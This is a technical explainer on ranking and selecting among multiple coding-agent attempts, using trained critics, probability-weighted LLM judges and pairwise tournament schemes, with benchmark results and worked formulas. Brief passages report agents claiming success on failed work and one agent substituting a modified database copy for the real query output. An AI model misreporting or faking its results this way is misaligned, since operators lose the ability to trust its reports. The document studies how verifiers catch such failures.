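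Developers who used other groups' critics on their own agents have had more modest results. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) introduces three repair agents and uses openly available critics to choose among 32 attempts by each. The largest agent solves 62.2% of tasks in one attempt, and selection raised that by 4.5 points. The smaller agents gained up to 7.9 points. At 16 attempts, the success rate after selection was about 15 points below pass@N, and the gap kept widening with more attempts.

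### Training a critic on every step

A yes/no critic learns from one label per attempt. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a critic that learns a value for every action instead, which Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes. The final action has the value 1 if the finished code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each earlier action has 0.99 times the value of the next one:

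$$r_t = 0.99\, r_{t+1}$$

Wang took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, added a layer that outputs a number instead of a word, and fine-tuned it to predict a target value for each action. In a successful attempt, the target is 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, so an action 50 steps before the end has a target of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Every action in a failed attempt has a target of zero.

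Using this critic to choose among five attempts raised OpenHands' score in April 2025 from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4%, a gain of 29 tasks out of 500. Wang reports that it worked better than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts. An early action's target depends only on the final outcome and the number of steps left, so a sensible first step still counts as worthless if the attempt later goes wrong. With enough attempts, such cases should partly average out.

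### Critics outside their training data

Most critics learn from benchmark tasks, where tests supply the labels. OpenHands later trained a critic on data from real use, where labels are scarce. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected about 150,000 pieces of work that the agent did for users. They measured success by *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the code the project finally accepted, but this measure was available for only 4% of the work. To learn from the rest, they had a reasoning model label every piece with up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing, a misunderstood request or a frustrated user. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict both the features and success.

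Wang, Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the critic on SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts per task. They counted only the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. On these tasks, a random pick was correct 57.9% of the time. A critic trained only on benchmark-style tasks did much worse, at 45.6%. One trained only on code survival reached 63.6%, and one trained on both code survival and the features reached 73.8%. This last critic beat random choice by 15.9 points, which means about 24 more tasks solved, or 4.7 points on the full benchmark.

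Some of the gain may come from telling two models apart. Each pool contained four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5, so a critic could do well by favouring the stronger model's style. When all four attempts came from the same model, the best critic beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The version without the behavioural features gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.1 on Opus's. An operator who changes the agent's underlying model therefore needs to test the critic again, because it may do worse than random choice on the new model's attempts.

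### Simulating the tests

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-word answer with a simulated test run. Its 32-billion-parameter critic takes a patch and a set of tests, reasons through what would happen if the tests ran, and writes a report of which ones would pass. It then gives a verdict of 1 if all of them would pass and 0 otherwise. The system runs the critic three times and averages the verdicts. In a smaller training experiment, having the model reason before giving its verdict raised verdict accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

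Sun and colleagues used this critic to choose among eight attempts by their own agent. The success rate rose from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% for the R2E-Gym critic and 59.6% for the OpenHands critic on the same attempts. With their critic, the success rate rose with every added attempt, while it levelled off after about five with the R2E-Gym critic and fluctuated with the OpenHands critic.

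The comparison is unfair, however, because the critic's prompt includes the human fix and the benchmark's own FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests, according to the paper's appendices. The older critics work without this information, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have it. The agent also had indirect help, because the output of its commands came from a second simulator that had access to the human fix. The 68.2% therefore measures how well a model can predict the results of known tests, and the critic would probably do worse on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

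Even with the answer key, the critic made many mistakes. On a separate set of attempts, 75.4% of its verdicts were right, it accepted 77.0% of the correct attempts, and 77.9% of the attempts it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it also accepted about 27% of the incorrect attempts.

### Combining tests with a critic

Jain and colleagues argue that tests and critics have different weaknesses. Tests provide direct evidence of what a patch does, but they often give a correct and an incorrect patch the same score. A critic's score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it nearly always ranks one patch above another, but the ranking may be based on something irrelevant to whether the patch is correct.

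In one example of the problem, the critic accepted an incorrect attempt at another SymPy bug. Jain and colleagues found that the critic's attention weights were highest on the agent's own statements that it had reproduced the issue, handled the edge cases and found that the fix worked. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what drives a model's answer, but a second experiment is consistent with this finding. A critic trained to read only the final patch solved 37.6% of tasks, compared with 42.8% for one that read the whole attempt. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that critics rely on features other than the patch. Some of those features are useful evidence, such as the output of commands the agent ran, which may show that a fix works.

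Their combined method uses the critic twice. It first discards all but the n attempts with the highest critic scores, and then ranks the rest by

$$s_k = s_k^{\text{tests}} + s_k^{\text{critic}}$$

The test score is a whole number and the critic's score is at most 1, so in practice the critic only breaks ties. Suppose three patches pass eight, eight and five new tests, and the critic gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. Their totals are 8.6, 8.3 and 5.9, so the first patch wins, although the critic alone would have chosen the third.

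With 26 attempts the combination solved 51.0% of tasks, compared with 43.7% for tests alone and 42.8% for the critic alone. That is 55% of the headroom, nearly twice what either recovered separately. Most parts of the method contributed something:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Critic with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Full method, with new tests from an older system that doesn't explore the code | 48.8% |
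| Full method, without first discarding low-scoring attempts | 49.8% |
| Full method | 51.0% |

The regression tests alone account for more than half of the improvement over the critic, even though they usually can't check whether the bug is gone. Discarding low-scoring attempts first probably helps because it leaves fewer wrong patches that a toxic test could move up the ranking.

Later systems have kept this design. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that recent open agents use. A critic scores every attempt and keeps half, regression tests and then generated tests narrow down that half, and the critic's scores decide among those that remain. When Han and colleagues tried four critics in this procedure, with 16 attempts per task, the best and worst differed by 1.1 to 3.1 points, depending on the agent. Shum and colleagues found a much larger spread among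 critics working alone, which suggests that the tests make up for some of a critic's weaknesses, although the two studies used different agents and critics.

### Signals from the model that made the attempt

A critic has to reread every attempt from the beginning. For one agent that Han and colleagues studied, generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000. They replaced the critic's first reading with information the agent's model had already computed.

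A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Han and colleagues averaged these states at each step of an attempt, separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the outputs. They then measured each average's distance to the nearest average from 1,383 successful training attempts and to the nearest from 1,383 failed ones. An attempt ranks highly if its states are closer to those of successes for all three kinds of text, with later steps counting more. The final ranking also uses scores from a simple model trained on the same kind of data. The top half of the attempts then go on to the tests and the usual critic.

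This cut the tokens spent on verification by 49% to 62%, with no loss of accuracy compared with each agent's standard procedure. The agent in the example succeeded on 60.1% of tasks instead of 59.3%, a difference of about four tasks. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it works only with models that the operator runs directly.

The probabilities that a model gives its own words are another signal of this kind. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the Klear team at the Chinese company Kuaishou tested several selectors on attempts by its own 8-billion-parameter agent. One of them measures the model's confidence at each token. Let q₁ be the probability that the model gives its favourite candidate for the token, q₂ that of its second choice, and so on, typically down to the hundredth. The confidence is then

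$$C = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \cdots + \log q_{100}}{100}$$

C is large when the model is nearly certain of the next token, because the other 99 candidates then have tiny probabilities, and small when many tokens are plausible. The system averages C over the whole attempt and submits the attempt with the highest average.

The team compared confidence with majority voting, with the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, and with knockout tournaments in which a language model compared attempts in groups. Most of these selectors brought small or inconsistent gains. On a benchmark of tool use, the tournaments worked fairly well with two attempts but got worse with larger pools, and a bigger judge did not help much. Confidence improved results the most steadily. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 45.2% with eight attempts, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. On the tool-use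 benchmark, it reached 76.7% with 16 attempts, up from 71.5%. Both results were still well below pass@N.

None of the selectors in that comparison ran tests or was a critic trained on labelled attempts, so the result doesn't conflict with the larger gains from SWE-RM or R2E-Gym's combined method. It suggests that an operator without tests or a trained critic should try the model's own confidence before using a judge. However, confidence can't expose a mistake that the model makes with certainty, and if all the attempts at a task share such a mistake, they may all score highly.

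## Why do scores tie or saturate, and what makes them finer?

An operator with neither tests nor a trained critic can still ask a general-purpose model to score each attempt, for example from 1 to 5, but many attempts then get the same score. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, with one correct and one incorrect attempt in each pair. In 26.7% of single judgements, both attempts got the same score. When several attempts tie for the best score, best-of-n selection has to be random among them.

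### Why different attempts get the same score

Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible score. If the probability of a 5 is 60% for one attempt and 90% for another, the model will usually write "5" for both, and the written scores won't show that it was less certain about the first.

Ties are especially likely at the top of the scale. A failed attempt often looks finished, with code that runs and a closing message that reports success. If the judge doesn't notice a mistake, it gives the attempt full marks, and a correct attempt can't score any higher. Scores that bunch up at the end of a scale are called *saturated*.

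Asking for a score out of 100 doesn't necessarily prevent ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on chatbot answers rather than agent attempts. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the scores were compared with reference ratings. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. When two scores differed, the better answer had the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%, barely better than guessing. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

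Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't improve selection either, because it can't break a tie or reverse a wrong ranking. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit the reference ratings better, without changing the order of the answers. The overall correlation with the ratings rose by about 23% on average, but selection did not improve.

### Why separate scores may not be comparable

When a model scores attempts in separate calls, a 4 in one call may not mean the same as a 4 in another. The instructions can define the top and bottom of the scale, but the model still has to decide how many points to take off for a skipped check or an untested case, and it may be stricter with one attempt than with the next. A trained critic should be more consistent, because it has learned one standard from thousands of labelled attempts.

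A judge that reads only one attempt can also miss what was possible. In the failed attempt at `query-optimize`, the agent started the slow original query twice and gave up both times, the second time after 5 minutes and 2 seconds. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed up the query, and used the copy's output as its reference. A judge that saw only this attempt might accept the copy as a sensible workaround. In the correct attempt, the original query finished after 5 minutes and 3 seconds, which suggests that the first agent gave up just before it would have had the real output.

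Landesberg also gave GPT-5 3,662 pairs of answers that it had separately scored as equal, but whose reference ratings differed, and asked which answer was better. It chose one in 97.9% of cases and was right about 78.5% of the time, so it could often recognise a difference that its scores did not show. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, however, comparing every pair led to worse selections than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a smaller trial with GPT-5.

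### Using the probabilities behind a score

The trained critics described earlier avoid most ties by using the probability of "yes" instead of the word itself. LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method that Kwok and colleagues propose, applies this idea to a longer scale and a general-purpose model, with no extra training. It works like this:

1. The judge receives the task, two attempts and one criterion, such as whether the attempt meets all the requirements. The prompt tells it to analyse both attempts and then score each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct), with 10 as borderline.
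2. The judge writes each score as a letter, so that every level of the scale is a single token.
3. At the place where each score appears, the system looks up the probability of all 20 letters, not only the one that the judge wrote. Gemini can return at most 20 alternatives per token, according to Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, so a 20-level scale uses the full allowance.
4. The system multiplies the value of each level by its probability and adds up the results. This gives the *expected value* of the score.
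5. It repeats the judgement several times for each of several criteria and averages the results.

In the k-th judgement on criterion c, the expected score of attempt τ at task x is

$$e_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi(v_g)\, p_k(v_g \mid x, c, \tau, \tau')$$

and the attempt's final score is the average over all the judgements:

$$R = \frac{e_{1,1} + e_{1,2} + \cdots + e_{C,K}}{CK}$$

C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, and G is the number of levels. p_k is the probability that the judge gives level v_g in repeat k, and φ(v_g) is that level's numerical value. τ′ is the other attempt in the prompt.

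Suppose a judge scores two attempts once each on a single criterion, using a five-level scale. If it gives the first attempt a 5 with probability 0.6, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.1, the expected score is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. If it gives the second a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, the expected score is 4.9. An ordinary judge would most likely write "5" for both.

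Kwok and colleagues leave τ′ out of their version of the formula, but the judge always receives two attempts. It scores each one separately, though the score of one can depend on the other, so the method mixes scoring and comparison. For pools of more than two attempts, a tournament combines the scores from different pairs.

### What each refinement adds

Kwok and colleagues tested the three parts of the method by measuring Gemini 2.5 Flash's pairwise accuracy as a judge of 200 attempts by various agents at Terminal-Bench tasks.

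| What they changed | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeats, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from one to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

A granularity of 1 appears to mean using only the most likely score instead of all 20 probabilities, since every attempt would tie on a scale with a single level. The first two gains can't be added together, because both tests seem to end at the same setting of 20 levels and 16 repeats.

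The researchers attribute the benefit of granularity to a clearer separation between correct and incorrect attempts. They measure separation by dividing the average score gap by its standard deviation, and this ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal curve, such a small rise would increase accuracy by less than one point. The actual gain was 4.4 points, so much of it probably comes from breaking ties.

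Repeating the judgement averages out random error. It also breaks many of an ordinary judge's ties, which fell from 26.7% of pairs with one judgement to 5.5% with 16. But if we again assume normal curves, the rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% implies that unlimited repeats would bring it only to about 78%. The judge would still misrank more than a fifth of the pairs because those errors are systematic.

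The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Using all three gave 1.9 points more than using the best one alone. But it takes three times as many judgements, so some of the gain may come from averaging rather than from the different questions. With only 200 attempts, some of it could also be chance.

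### The same pair judged 100 times

Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the `query-optimize` pair 100 times to show what an ordinary score loses. The judge reliably detected that the failed attempt had used a modified copy of the database. But it described the difference mildly, calling one attempt "slightly cleaner", and then usually gave both the same score. The last column of the table shows the expected number of correct choices if a coin flip settles each tie.

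| How the system reads the score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Correct attempt lower | Right choices with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

Comparing 77 with 12 overstates the improvement, because an operator who has to submit something would pick the correct attempt in half of the ties. The fair comparison is 77 with 56. That is still a clear gain, so the probabilities do carry information about this pair. The expected value correctly resolved at least 57 of the 88 ties on the five-level scale.

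The finer 20-level score also introduced mistakes. It ranked the failed attempt first 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. A tie shows that the judge hasn't chosen between the attempts, and an operator who can run another test may prefer that to a ranking that looks confident but is wrong a quarter of the time. A very small gap between two fine-grained scores could serve as the same warning, if the system doesn't treat every gap as a decision.

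Repeating the ordinary judge more times would also help on this pair. If 12% of its judgements favour the correct attempt and the rest are ties, 16 judgements have an 87% chance of breaking the tie correctly. The finer score gives more information per call, which matters most when the operator can make only a few calls.

### Finer scores compared with a better judge

Some companies don't reveal the probabilities. Kwok and colleagues say the public interfaces for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return only text. To work around this, they have GPT-5.5 read both attempts and write an analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the attempts and the analysis and supplies the score probabilities. They compared this method with GPT-5.5's own scores from 1 to 10.

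With one judgement, the two-model method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5 alone. However, this measure counts every tie as a mistake, and GPT-5.5 tied on 10.9% of pairs. Counting ties as half right, as they would be with coin flips, removes the advantage:

| Judgements per pair | GPT-5.5 alone, ties count as wrong | GPT-5.5 alone, ties count as half | Two-model method |
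|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

On average, the added probabilities did no better than coin flips, unlike in the `query-optimize` example. One possible reason is that the probabilities came from Gemini, whose uncertainty about a score may be a poor guide to GPT-5.5's.

Adding analysis from GPT-5.5, the stronger model, raised accuracy more than repeating the judgement 16 times did. On the same set of pairs, a single fine-grained judgement by Gemini alone was right 74.7% of the time, and adding GPT-5.5's analysis raised this to 80.1%. An operator choosing between a weaker judge whose probabilities are available and a stronger one whose probabilities aren't should therefore test both, counting each tie as half correct.

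### How much the selection results show

For selection, Kwok and colleagues used the 20-level scale with eight repeats and three criteria, or 24 judgements for each pair of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge on both coding benchmarks. An earlier version of the work, published in April by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), used a different agent. The table includes that result, as well as a test with much larger pools in which the judge compared every pair.

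| Benchmark | Candidate pool for each task | Baseline | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, April version | Five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, larger pools | 20 attempts in the Terminus-2 harness | 52.6% | 67.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.8% | 78.2% |
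| MedAgentBench | Five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

The baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, except on SWE-bench Verified, where it is the score of Opus 4.5, the best of the three models. MedAgentBench tests agents on medical tasks in a simulated patient record system. Correctness checks for such tasks take a lot of work to write, so a judge that doesn't need them would be especially useful there.

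The first Terminal-Bench gain is about three tasks out of 89, which is small enough for luck to matter. The number of tasks that random choice solves varies between draws, and how much it varies depends on how the successes are spread across tasks, which the averages don't show. Random choice would match the verifier's 77 solved tasks about 3% of the time if each task with mixed results had one correct attempt in five, and about 16% of the time if each had four.

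Other results make luck a less likely explanation. The April version gained about four tasks with a different agent. With 20 attempts per task, the attempts the verifier chose solved 60 tasks, compared with an average of 47 for random choice. Chance would very rarely produce a difference of 13 tasks, so the method chooses better than at random. How much it gains with five attempts from a strong agent is still uncertain.

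On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier solved seven more tasks out of 500 than Opus 4.5 alone. This is a net figure, so its reliability depends on how often the verifier's choice changed the outcome. For example, the verifier might have solved 22 tasks that Opus failed and failed 15 that Opus solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in six. The evidence would be much stronger if the verifier had gained seven tasks and lost none.

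Kwok and colleagues also report results with two other harnesses to show that the method is not tied to one agent. With five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 in the Terminus-Kira harness, selection reached 79.4%, compared with 74.7% for the same model on the public leaderboard. With GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus-2, it reached 71.2%, but the comparison scores come from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the models differ, the gap in scores doesn't measure how much selection helped.

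## How does pairwise judging turn comparisons into one winner?

With two attempts, the operator submits the one the judge prefers. With more than two, the operator needs a schedule of which attempts to compare and a rule for combining the results. For sixteen attempts, which form 120 pairs, the schedules in this section require between 15 and 120 comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Several of these methods draw on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each attempt i a single number, its strength s_i. The probability that the judge prefers attempt i to attempt j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

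$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The model makes strong predictions about pairs the judge hasn't compared. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B to C 75% of the time (3 to 1). The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that the judge will prefer A to C with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time.

Adding the same amount to every strength does not change these probabilities. Wins and losses therefore show which attempts are better than others, but not whether any of them is correct. A tournament among 16 wrong attempts still has a winner, so an operator who would rather submit nothing than a bad patch needs a separate check for correctness.

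Kwok and colleagues rescale their judge's scores to run from 0 to 1, then use them as strengths in the formula to calculate preferences. Because the gap between two scores can't exceed 1, even the highest possible score against the lowest counts as only 73% of a win. A score of 15 against 10 on the 20-level scale counts as 57%. Over this range the curve is almost a straight line, so averaging an attempt's preferences ranks it roughly by its average score margin over its opponents.

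### Cycles

If one number describes each attempt, a judge that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. Real judges can break this rule. Suppose a judge prefers whichever attempt is better on more of three criteria, and three attempts rank like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | A | B | C |
| Output has the expected form | B | C | A |
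| Logs are free of errors | C | A | B |

A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No set of strengths can produce this cycle. A similar cycle can occur without explicit criteria if the judge focuses on whatever difference stands out in each pair.

In a round robin, where every attempt meets every other, the three attempts in this cycle each win once and tie. In a knockout, one of the three skips the first round and always wins, so the draw alone decides the result. If A skips it, for example, B beats C and then loses to A. A cycle among wrong attempts does no harm, however, if a correct attempt beats all of them.

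### Order effects

The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't account for the order in which the judge reads the attempts, although some judges favour whichever comes first or last. Suppose a judge would give the correct attempt 15 points and the wrong one 14 on content alone, but adds 2 points to whichever it reads first. If it reads the wrong attempt first, that attempt wins by 16 points to 15.

- With the correct attempt first, the scores are 17 and 14, and the correct attempt leads by 3.
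- With the wrong attempt first, the scores are 16 for the wrong attempt and 15 for the correct one, which trails by 1.

The average lead over the two orders is 1 point, which equals the gap on content. If the system recorded only wins, the result would be one win each, and this lead would be lost.

Swapping removes only the preference for a slot that all attempts share. Let g be attempt i's lead on content, and let b_i and b_j be the points that each attempt gains from coming first. The average lead over both orders is

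$$\frac{(g + b_i) + (g - b_j)}{2} = g + \frac{b_i - b_j}{2}$$

Equal bonuses cancel. If a confident opening helps one attempt more when the judge reads it first, half of the difference remains.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order avoids the extra calls and puts each attempt first in about half of its comparisons. The judge's slot preference then cancels on average, though not exactly in any one tournament.

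### Comparing every pair, or a sample of pairs

A round robin compares each of the N attempts with every other and submits the one with the most wins or the highest average preference. This takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 attempts. They can all run at the same time, and a single bad judgement affects only one of an attempt's 15 results.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool, so large pools require judging only a sample of pairs. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) worked with up to 5,000 programs for each part of a problem at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Comparing every pair of 5,000 programs would have taken about 12.5 million judgements. Instead, they grouped programs that gave the same outputs on generated test inputs and chose one program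 to represent each group. Each representative played ten matches against random opponents, in random order, and they ranked the groups by their representatives' wins.

The contest allows 50 submissions per problem, so the tournament had to rank the attempts well, which is easier than picking a single winner. The final score rose as Samadi and colleagues increased the number of matches from one to ten, then largely levelled off. Ranking by wins earned 446.75 of 600 points, compared with 441.11 for ranking by the judge's average score in the same kind of match.

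With 16 attempts and ten matches each, this method would need 80 comparisons, a third fewer than the 120 in a round robin. The difference grows quickly as the number of attempts increases.

### Knockouts and their guarantee

A knockout uses the fewest comparisons. The system pairs the attempts at random, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one attempt is left. Sixteen attempts need 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 matches in four rounds. The judge can vote several times on each match, and the majority decides the winner.

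Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that this procedure can become as reliable as one likes, under two conditions on the task in question:

- The model produces a correct attempt with some probability p above zero, independently each time.
- For every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect attempt, each vote picks the correct one with probability at least q, where q is above one half. The votes are independent.

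With N attempts and K votes per match, the chance of submitting a wrong attempt is then at most

$$(1-p)^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil \, e^{-2K(q - 1/2)^2}$$

The term (1−p)^N is the chance that the pool contains no correct attempt. The rest of the expression is an upper bound on the chance that the judge eliminates a correct attempt in one of the rounds. Both fall towards zero as N and K grow.

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding attempts is enough, even with one vote per match. Each match is a best-of-two selection, so the knockout applies the formula for a pool of two in every round, with q as the judge's accuracy:

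$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

If one attempt in 16 is correct on average and q is 0.8, the knockout submits a correct attempt 33% of the time with a pool of 16, 62% with 64, 87% with 256 and 97% with 1,024. Few operators could afford that many agent runs, but by the same formula, doubling the pool never lowers the chance of submitting a correct attempt as long as the conditions hold. The Klear team's tournaments on tool use got worse with larger pools, probably because their judge too often preferred wrong attempts.

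The condition on the judge is demanding because it must hold for every pair. A judge that is right 80% of the time overall still fails the condition if it usually prefers even one kind of wrong attempt to a correct one. Chen and colleagues themselves call the condition restrictive.

The knockout's tests used multiple-choice questions and mathematics, not agent tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of a mixture of two open models rose from 45% with one solution to 55% with 64. On a subset of questions that seemed to meet both conditions in an earlier run, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. The mixture did better than either model alone in larger pools, possibly because a second model can help where the first is only guessing. If one judge is right 70% of the time on a question and the other 50%, using each for half of the votes averages 60%,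 which is enough for the guarantee.

### One correct attempt among 16

Suppose exactly one of 16 attempts is correct, and the judge picks it with probability 80% in any match. To win the knockout it must survive four rounds, which happens 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. What extra votes can do about this depends on the kind of error:

| Votes per match | Judge calls | Correct attempt wins if errors are random | Correct attempt wins if the judge always misjudges the same 20% of pairs |
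|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 45 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 75 | 79% | 41% |
| 9 | 135 | 92% | 41% |

If each vote is independent and right 80% of the time, a majority of nine is right 98% of the time, and four such majorities in a row are all right about 92% of the time. If the judge always prefers certain wrong attempts to the correct one, all nine votes repeat the same mistake. In either case, an even number of votes wastes one, because four votes with ties settled at random are exactly as accurate as three.

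Chen and colleagues' bound is much more conservative than these figures. With nine votes per match, it puts the chance of eliminating the correct attempt at no more than 79%, while the actual chance is 8%. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 25 votes per match. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose for setting the number of votes.

Based on agent data, a real judge seems closer to the last column. Kwok and colleagues' judge ranked 74.7% of Terminal-Bench pairs correctly with one judgement per pair and 77.5% with 16. At those average rates, a correct attempt would beat wrong ones in four straight rounds 31% of the time with one judgement and 36% with 16, so 16 times as many calls would add about five points. The true figures could be lower, because the wrong attempts that reach later rounds tend to be the ones the judge is most likely to favour.

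A round robin tolerates judging errors better. With the same 80% accuracy, the correct attempt wins 12 of its 15 matches on average. If the judge has no consistent preference among the wrong attempts, each of them wins about seven. The correct attempt then finishes first roughly three times in four, and the whole round robin takes 120 calls. Because the judge sees each pair only once, this result is the same whether its errors are random or systematic. The nine-vote knockout uses a similar number of calls and does better if the errors are random, but much worse if they are systematic.

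Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for choosing by average win rate, which requires some correct attempts to have a higher average win rate than any incorrect one. The judge can consistently get some pairs wrong, as long as the correct attempt wins enough of its other comparisons. The method still fails if one kind of wrong attempt beats nearly everything. The guarantee is also far too loose for small pools. If the best correct attempts lead by 30 percentage points in average win rate, guaranteeing a 90% success rate takes about 980 attempts.

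On GPQA, comparing each of 16 solutions with four or five random opponents was about as accurate as comparing it with all 15 others.

### Swiss rounds

A Swiss tournament, common in chess, lets every player continue after a loss and pairs players with similar records. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, adapt it to self-verification. The model reads two attempts at a time and scores each from 1 to 10. The tournament has two phases:

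1. In the coverage phase, each attempt meets at least two opponents. The first pairs are random, and later ones match attempts with similar results so far.
2. In the Swiss phase, the system sorts the attempts by their results. Starting at the top, it pairs each attempt with the closest available rival among the next eight, and repeats this until the budget runs out.

At a budget of two comparisons per attempt, 16 attempts get 32 comparisons. That is enough for two coverage rounds and two Swiss rounds of eight comparisons each. Every comparison involves two attempts, so each attempt is typically compared four times.

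Close matches are informative because their results are hard to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a match gives about the gap in strength between two attempts is proportional to P(1−P), where P is the probability that one attempt wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one attempt wins 90% of the time. However, the model assumes that strength means correctness. If the judge finds a wrong attempt as convincing as a correct one, more close matches between them may only measure the judge's preference for style more precisely.

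Singh and colleagues give decisive results more weight than narrow ones. If attempt i scores r_i and its opponent scores r_j, the match has weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\; 0.1\right)$$

and the attempt's final score is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. (The paper's text lists these values in reverse, but its pseudocode counts a win as 1.)

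Take an attempt that wins one match 8–3 and loses another 6–7. The win has weight 5/9 and the loss 1/9, so the weighted win rate is

$$\frac{5/9 \times 1 + 1/9 \times 0}{5/9 + 1/9} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Counting wins alone would give 0.5. The weights make the clear win count more than the narrow loss, which is reasonable if larger score gaps mean more reliable judgements.

The weights don't change an unbeaten attempt's score. An attempt that wins four matches 6–5 gets 1.0, while one that wins three matches 10–1 and loses another 5–6 gets 0.96. The win rate also doesn't account for opponents' strength, and Swiss rounds give the leaders the hardest opponents. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the results would correct for that.

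The order in which the judge sees two attempts could also skew the result. In the pseudocode, the higher-ranked attempt in each Swiss pair takes the first slot, and the order is never swapped. Unless the actual code shuffles the order, a judge that favours the first slot would help the current leaders stay ahead.

### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

Kwok and colleagues use a small set of promising attempts, called pivots, as opponents for all the others:

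1. The system arranges the N attempts in a random ring and compares each with the next. Every attempt plays two matches, one in each slot.
2. The k attempts with the highest average preference become the pivots.
3. Each of the other attempts meets every pivot, and the pivots meet each other.
4. The system averages each attempt's preferences over all its matches and submits the attempt with the highest average.

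The number of comparisons is

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 16 attempts and three pivots, this gives 16 + 39 + 3 = 58 comparisons. The system actually makes between 52 and 54, because it skips pairs it already compared in the ring.

In the ring, each attempt appears once in each slot, so a consistent preference for one slot cancels out. The later matches lack this balance in the published pseudocode, which always lists the pivot second when it meets another attempt. If the code follows that order, a judge that favours the first slot would mark down all the pivots in most of their matches. Randomising the slot order in these matches would fix the problem without adding comparisons.

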